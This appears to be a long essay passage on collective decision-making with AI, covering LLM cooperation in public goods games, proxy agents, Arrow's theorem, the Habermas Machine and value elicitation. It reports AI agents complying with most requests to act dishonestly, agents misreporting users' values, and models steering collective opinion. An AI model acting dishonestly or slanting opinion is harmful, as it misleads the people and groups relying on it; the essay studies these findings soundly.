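People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave an average of 18.3 tokens. The o1 and o3 models are trained to reason at length before answering, and this reasoning led some of them to free ride. In one case, o1-mini's explanation was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But reasoning does not always lead to free riding, since o3-mini at medium effort never gave 5 tokens or fewer.

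Newer results suggest that a model's developer predicts how often it cooperates better than its reasoning ability does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including Prisoner's Dilemmas and three public goods games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

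Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Some models stopped cooperating in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for nine of the leading models, so their exact figures are uncertain.

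Memory may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which includes a three-player public goods game, reports that giving language models longer recall made them less cooperative. This could be a problem for Krier's agents, which are supposed to learn about their users and neighbours over years.

A town could not safely assume that agents would contribute to a shared good, since a software update might change their behaviour. But these models were playing for themselves rather than for users. A proxy agent that contributes its user's money when the user would rather free-ride is cooperating with the group but being disloyal to its user.

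### Who would make the agents honest

If every agent knew exactly what its user wanted and reported it truthfully, values would no longer be private, so Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem would not apply. The residents' association could then calculate Lindahl's charges from the reports.

But A would have little reason to use such an agent, since A would still save 10 by reporting 60 instead of 80. Krier wants users to have great freedom to adjust their agents, and expects competition to drive out agents that don't serve their users well. On the quiet street, the agent that serves A best understates A's value, so the same competition would favor agents that misreport. Shahidi and colleagues expect something similar in ordinary markets, where consumers' agents may withhold information to get lower prices.

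Current models also seem unlikely to refuse. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people. A developer could train its agents to be stricter, but A could switch to another developer's agent or tell the stricter agent that quiet is worth 60.

The town could instead require everybody to use its own agent. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent that belongs to the platform a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers use it only on the premises. They note that it may steer people towards what the platform wants. Residents might reasonably fear the same of a council's agent and be careful about what they tell it.

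Hadfield and Koh point out that agents might also be able to read each other's code. An agent could then contribute only if the other agent was running the same program, which makes cooperation possible even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This could stop A's and B's agents from free-riding on each other, but it would not show whether A and B had told their agents the truth or bind a resident who stayed out.

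A law against false reports would be hard to enforce, because a court would have to establish what a quiet Sunday is worth to A. The pivot mechanism avoids that difficulty, and agents could submit 10,000 households' values to it overnight. The town would still have to make every household take part and pay its share of the cost, including those that wanted no rule.

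## Votes, discussion and reasons in place of prices

Most of the methods described so far measure preferences in money. This lets a town compare the value of a quiet Sunday with a warden's wages, but it also lets a rich household's mild wish outweigh a poor household's strong one, and it leaves out people's reasons. A town could instead hold a vote, or have residents discuss the matter until they agree. But a vote may not give a consistent answer, and discussion can change the preferences it is meant to collect.

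### A vote with no winner

Three shopkeepers must agree on whether the shops on their street should be closed on Sundays, open for half the day, or open all day. The baker wants a day off. The grocer sells mostly in the morning. The café owner makes her money in the afternoon, so she would rather the shops stayed closed than opened for half the day.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
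|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Closed | Half-day | Open |
| Grocer | Half-day | Open | Closed |
| Café owner | Open | Closed | Half-day |

Two of the three voters prefer closed to half-day, two prefer half-day to open, and two prefer open to closed. Whichever option they adopt, a majority would rather have another. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

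Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

1. The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
2. The group's ranking is consistent, so if closed is above half-day and half-day is above open, closed is above open.
3. If every member ranks one option above another, so does the group.
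4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.

Arrow's theorem states that the only rules meeting all four requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one particular member's preferences.

The reason is easiest to see for a rule that treats all three shopkeepers alike and all three options alike. By the fourth requirement, such a rule must treat every two-to-one split between two options the same way. If the majority wins, the rankings in the table produce a cycle. If the minority wins, they produce the same cycle in reverse. If the two options tie, a problem arises when the grocer ranks half-day first, closed second and open third, and the café owner ranks closed first, open second and half-day third. Closed then ties with half-day, and half-day ties with open, yet all three shopkeepers rank closed above open. Arrow proved that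 rules that treat people or options unequally also fail, unless one person dictates the result.

Voting rules in use generally fail the fourth requirement. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Suppose three households rank closed first, half-day second and open third, and two rank half-day first, open second and closed third. Half-day wins by 7 points to 6. If the two households then move closed above open, closed wins by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind about closed against half-day. If the two households really prefer closed to open, they would therefore gain by ranking closed last, as one would expect from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

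### Adding gains and multiplying them

Arrow's theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so it may not apply when some rankings will not occur. If the café owner ranked half-day above closed, the options could be placed on a line from closed to half-day to open, and each person would like an option less the further it was from their favourite in either direction. Half-day would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one. Opening hours often fit this pattern, but a choice among three official languages may not.

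Another way around Arrow's result is to find out how strongly people feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical scores alone are not enough, because the result still holds if nobody can compare one person's points with another's. If people's gains and losses are comparable, a group can add them up. If the group can tell who is worst off, it can choose whatever is best for that person, as the philosopher John Rawls's work suggests. Another option is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies people's gains from an agreed starting point.

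In this example, shops are open on Sundays now, and three families score what they would gain from two alternatives.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 |
| Half-day | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

Adding the gains favours closing, while multiplying them favours a half day. Multiplying favours balanced gains because raising a gain from 1 to 2 increases the product as much as raising one from 10 to 20.

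The sum assumes that a point means the same to every family. If the third family had used a scale with ten times as many points, its gains would be 10 and 60, and the sum would favour the half day by 72 to 30. Both products would be ten times larger, so the product would still favour the half day. But the product depends on the starting point, and in a dispute over a custom that may be what people disagree about. If the families measured their gains from a situation in which each was 20 points worse off, the product would favour closing by 18,900 to 17,576, while the sum would still favour closing.

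The product is also not a sensible measure when somebody loses. Nash considered only deals that leave everyone at least as well off as no deal, so A and B would have to compensate C for the quiet-Sunday rule. The product of the three gains is then largest when they split the surplus of 20 equally, with A paying 73.33, B paying 63.33 and C receiving 46.67. This settles the division that Lindahl's principle left open, but requiring that nobody lose gives C a veto.

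Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans recruited online which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for every group, and another by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the equal one the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The remaining proposal was worse by both measures. Some participants also saw charts that showed the sums as areas or the products as volumes.

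| Share of answers in scenarios where sum and product disagreed | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal with the larger product | 67% to 76% | 54% |
| Proposal with the larger sum | 11% to 18% | 17% |

Even the chart designed to represent the sum increased support for the product. The result without charts is weaker than it looks, because 29% of those answers went to a proposal that neither rule favoured. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 42% of answers without charts picked it, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The word "compromise" may also have increased support for the product, since it suggests that everyone should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. Every group gained something from every proposal, so the study does not show how people would treat somebody like C.

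### The Habermas Machine

Voters can choose only among the options on the ballot. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, nobody could vote for an arrangement between staying in the European Union and a clean break (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023, *Generative Social Choice*). People can find such compromises by talking, but not in very large groups. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*). Language models can read thousands of opinions and write new proposals, so researchers began to try them as mediators.

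In 2022 a team at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that people with different views could accept. Its successor was the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

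1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. One language model writes many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on that person's paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the leading statements.
5. People rank these statements themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
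6. The machine uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements. People rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other. Arrow's theorem applies to the simulated election in the fourth step. The machine uses the Schulze method, which does not meet Arrow's fourth requirement but prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that using scores instead of rankings would have made it easier for people to gain influence by exaggerating.

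People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and the mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's practical advantage may be that it takes seconds instead of minutes. Revising the statement in response to criticism seems to have helped more. People preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further experiment showed that this was not just because the revised statement came later.

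Opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

On average, the mediator's statements gave minorities at least their proportional share of weight, although seeking approval could have led it to ignore them. The researchers estimated these weights by placing opinions and statements on a scale from one side of each question to the other. Minorities averaged 29% of a group and got 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

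The team also ran three weekly online sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for several positions rose.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The evidence was weaker for the shifts on national pride and the minimum wage than for the other two shifts.

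These results show that people can agree on a text, which is easier than agreeing on a rule. The baker and the café owner might both endorse a statement that Sunday hours should respect both rest and livelihoods, but still disagree about whether to open. Nobody in the experiments had to live under the outcome or pay for it.

### A short list in place of a single statement

Fish and colleagues developed a method called generative social choice, which keeps disagreement visible. It produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20. A language model has two tasks, to predict how well a statement expresses a person's view and to write statements that suit a given group. The method works as follows:

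1. Find the statement whose 20th-keenest supporter likes it as much as possible.
2. Match that statement with its 20 keenest supporters, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain.

If the model does both tasks perfectly, no group of 20 people is ignored, in the sense that no statement exists that all 20 would like to at least some level while each of them is matched to a statement they like less than that. If such a group existed, all 20 would still be available just before the method set aside the first of them. The method could then have picked the statement they share, so whichever statement it picked, all 20 of its supporters must like it to at least that level. The first member set aside is one of those supporters, which contradicts the assumption that every member of the group is matched to a statement below that level.

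The researchers tried the method on abortion policy, using the written views of 100 Americans to produce five statements. They then matched each of 100 other Americans to one of the statements, and 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A council could use such a list to see what residents think and roughly how many hold each view, but it would still need another way to choose the street's single Sunday rule.

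### Larger groups and AI representatives

Later researchers have studied what happens when the model makes mistakes or the group is large. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, divide a fixed number of words among opinions, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the text. They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse. On drug reviews and suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, their lists averaged 3.4 to 3.9 on a six-point scale, against 2.5 to 3.3 for simpler methods. However, the scores came from GPT-4o, not from the people whose opinions it had read. Its scores also correlated only weakly with the predictions it had made while building the lists, although both were meant to measure the same preferences.

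Ordinary summaries represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. A small model trained on 3,600 people's judgements scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with the judgements of 900 other people, so the finding is more reliable as a general warning than as a ranking of the models.

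In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement written to please thousands of people may be too bland to be useful, and that those people could not easily check whether it reflected what they had written. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all the clusters. Residents could check each step, but errors could build up. If each of the three steps gave a minority four-fifths of its proper weight, the final statement would give it only about half (0.8³ = 0.51).

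People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save work for organisers, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people find information and express themselves, but not to take over the discussion, because people benefit from having to justify their views and understand other people's. A representative might report its user's present opinion well enough, but it can't make that opinion better informed by talking to other representatives.

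Some critics also dispute that discussion should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be designed to reach consensus. A mediator that rewards agreement may steer the café owner towards a vague statement when the council needs to hear her disagreement.

Bias is a further danger, because a biased model could affect all 100 tables, while a biased human mediator affects only one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that several popular families of models shift texts in a particular direction when they draft or improve them, and that social networks can amplify the effect. On the social network X, a feature that explains posts favoured the anti-abortion side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions X gave the model.

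### Preferences without reasons

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to starting from preferences. A preference ranking records that someone puts one thing above another, but not why. A person who puts work before family may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and the ranking is the same. When economists infer preferences from behaviour, they count compulsive scrolling as something the user wants.

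Rankings also leave out reasons. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want to limit harmful speech because it values dignity and safety. The groups can debate these reasons, but their opposite rankings alone look like a difference in taste. On the quiet street, C might oppose the rule because he needs the income from Sunday repairs, or because he thinks neighbours shouldn't control each other's weekends. A payment of 40 addresses the first reason but may not address the second.

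Their third complaint is that preferences leave out the social meaning of an act. Bowing shows respect because a community treats it as a sign of respect. A model that assigns a person some private benefit from bowing omits this, much as Taylor argued that lists of individual benefits omit what a culture contributes.

Edelman and colleagues think that collecting people's values as plain text does not solve the problem. A slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political side. They propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support or improve on each other. For example, a model might count only things that are part of living well, and exclude things like wealth that are useful for getting something else. They admit that such models are "still mostly theoretical".

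The most developed example is the moral graph, designed by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman. They asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each person about what they would attend to when choosing a response, and treated these considerations as the person's values. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up mentioning the girl's chances to consult trusted mentors.

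Participants then compared pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation would become wiser. Each judgement added an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm used the arrows to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is an impressive figure on such a divisive subject, but the account comes partly from the method's designers, and approval of a process does not show that it found the wisest values. The graph also does not avoid Arrow's problem. Three people can disagree in a cycle about which value is wiser, as the shopkeepers did about Sundays. An algorithm can still pick a winner, but only by giving up one of Arrow's requirements. The winning value may also leave the decision open. Residents who agree that everyone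 needs rest they can count on must still decide how many hours to set aside for it.

### Who decides what counts as a value

Economists have a good reason to keep their models thin. If C wants to repair motorcycles on Sunday, a survey can count that wish without anyone judging whether it is worthy. A richer model needs a rule for which wishes to count, and people will disagree about the rule.

The abortion interviews show how much can depend on this judgement. A believer might say that their value was obedience to scripture, and that the interviewer had drawn out something milder, the wish to consult mentors. If so, the method would have changed the answer while appearing only to clarify it. Similar judgements may go unnoticed in other projects. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to involve the public in shaping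 AI, and identified several assumptions that the teams shared but mostly left unstated.

Edelman and colleagues answer that their models restrict the form of values and not their content, as grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. This is only partly convincing, since excluding wealth as a mere means already involves a judgement about how to live. Their better reply is that economists make such judgements too. Economists use some idea of what matters when they discount choices influenced by addiction or decide which two options to ask about. These judgements are easier to challenge if researchers state them. A council could record people's reasons beside their preferences and publish the result with and without the wishes a particular model would exclude.

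### Norms that people keep remaking

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has a different objection, which applies to both values and preferences. She argues that a norm is a pattern people maintain by how they treat each other, so a survey can't find it in any individual's mind. A paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the theory, which Hadfield developed with Barry Weingast. Every stable group has some way of classifying behaviour as acceptable or not, such as a court, a council of elders or just talk among neighbours. Members avoid what the group condemns because they expect others to criticise or exclude them for it, and they join in the criticism because they expect others to do the same.

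Suppose each resident of a street gains 5 points from mowing the lawn on Sunday and loses 1 for each neighbour who complains. Everybody mows if only three neighbours would complain, and nobody does if ten would. Neighbours complain only when they expect others to back them up, so either pattern could last on the same street with the same people. A survey of how much residents like mowing would not show which norm the street has, and a survey of the norm could be out of date once a few people had mowed without complaint.

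The paper concludes that any attempt to collect a society's values and build them into AI systems "will almost surely fail", because no list could anticipate every case. For example, an AI agent that buys goods for a shop may have to decide whether to drop a supplier accused on social media of not paying taxes. The agent would need to work out how the community currently judges such cases and where its members look for an authoritative answer.

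This is a strong argument against treating the result of one consultation as permanent, but a weaker one against consulting people at all. A council setting Sunday hours for next year needs to know what residents want now, and it can ask again later. The theory also explains how a norm survives, but not whether people are better off with it. In Riyadh, most of the husbands privately rejected the norm against wives working outside the home, but many followed it because they misjudged each other's views.

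### Institutions that shape their own judges

Hadfield goes further in her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), describing people's judgements as "fundamentally shaped by that shared infrastructure" of norms. If she is right, judging an institution by people's preferences is somewhat circular, because the institution helped form those preferences. Levy's synagogue example raised the same difficulty, since worshippers may value the synagogue partly because it taught them to.

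Suppose shops in a town of 1,000 households open on Sundays, and 400 households would like them to close that day. If the shops then closed on Sundays for ten years, 700 households would want to keep it that way. Of the 300 that changed their minds, 200 would have found that they enjoyed a day when everyone was free, and 100 would have stopped hoping for anything else.

| Preferences that count | Households in favour of closing |
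|---|---|
| Those people have now | 400 |
| Those they would have after the change | 700 |
| Those they would endorse on reflection | 600 |

Present preferences are the easiest to observe, and counting them respects the people who would have to live through the change. But these preferences tend to favour whatever already exists. The open town would stay open with 600 households in favour, while an identical town that started with closed Sundays would stay closed with 700 in favour. Present preferences may also reflect hardship. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

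Judging by later preferences leads to the odder result that each town should switch, and then switch back. The open town should close its shops, because 700 households would approve afterwards. The closed town should open its shops, because 600 would approve once they had got used to it. This standard also favours any institution that is good at making people like it, including a government that controls the schools and newspapers.

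Counting the preferences that people endorse on reflection avoids the worst of both problems. It includes the 200 households that discovered something they liked and leaves out the 100 that gave up. Edelman and colleagues suggest testing whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. But reflection is hard to observe, and the result can depend on how someone classifies the changes. If only 50 of the 300 households had come to enjoy the free day, support on reflection would be 450, and the town should leave its shops open.

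Discussion is one way to get closer to reflective preferences. In the Habermas Machine's online assembly, support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%, and a government that wanted reflective preferences might use the second figure. The researchers found no sign that the slant of the machine's statements explained such shifts, which is reassuring given how persuasive AI interviewers can be. But the assembly heard no experts and set aside no time to examine the facts. Participants had considered each other's opinions, and they might have changed their minds again after looking at evidence.

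People can also learn what they prefer by trying a rule. A town could close its shops for a year, vote again, and ask the households that changed their minds why they did. People who have lived under both rules can compare them better than people who know only one. A country that changes the language of its schools cannot do this, because by the time it can survey the results, most respondents will have grown up with the new language and few will know the old one well enough to compare.
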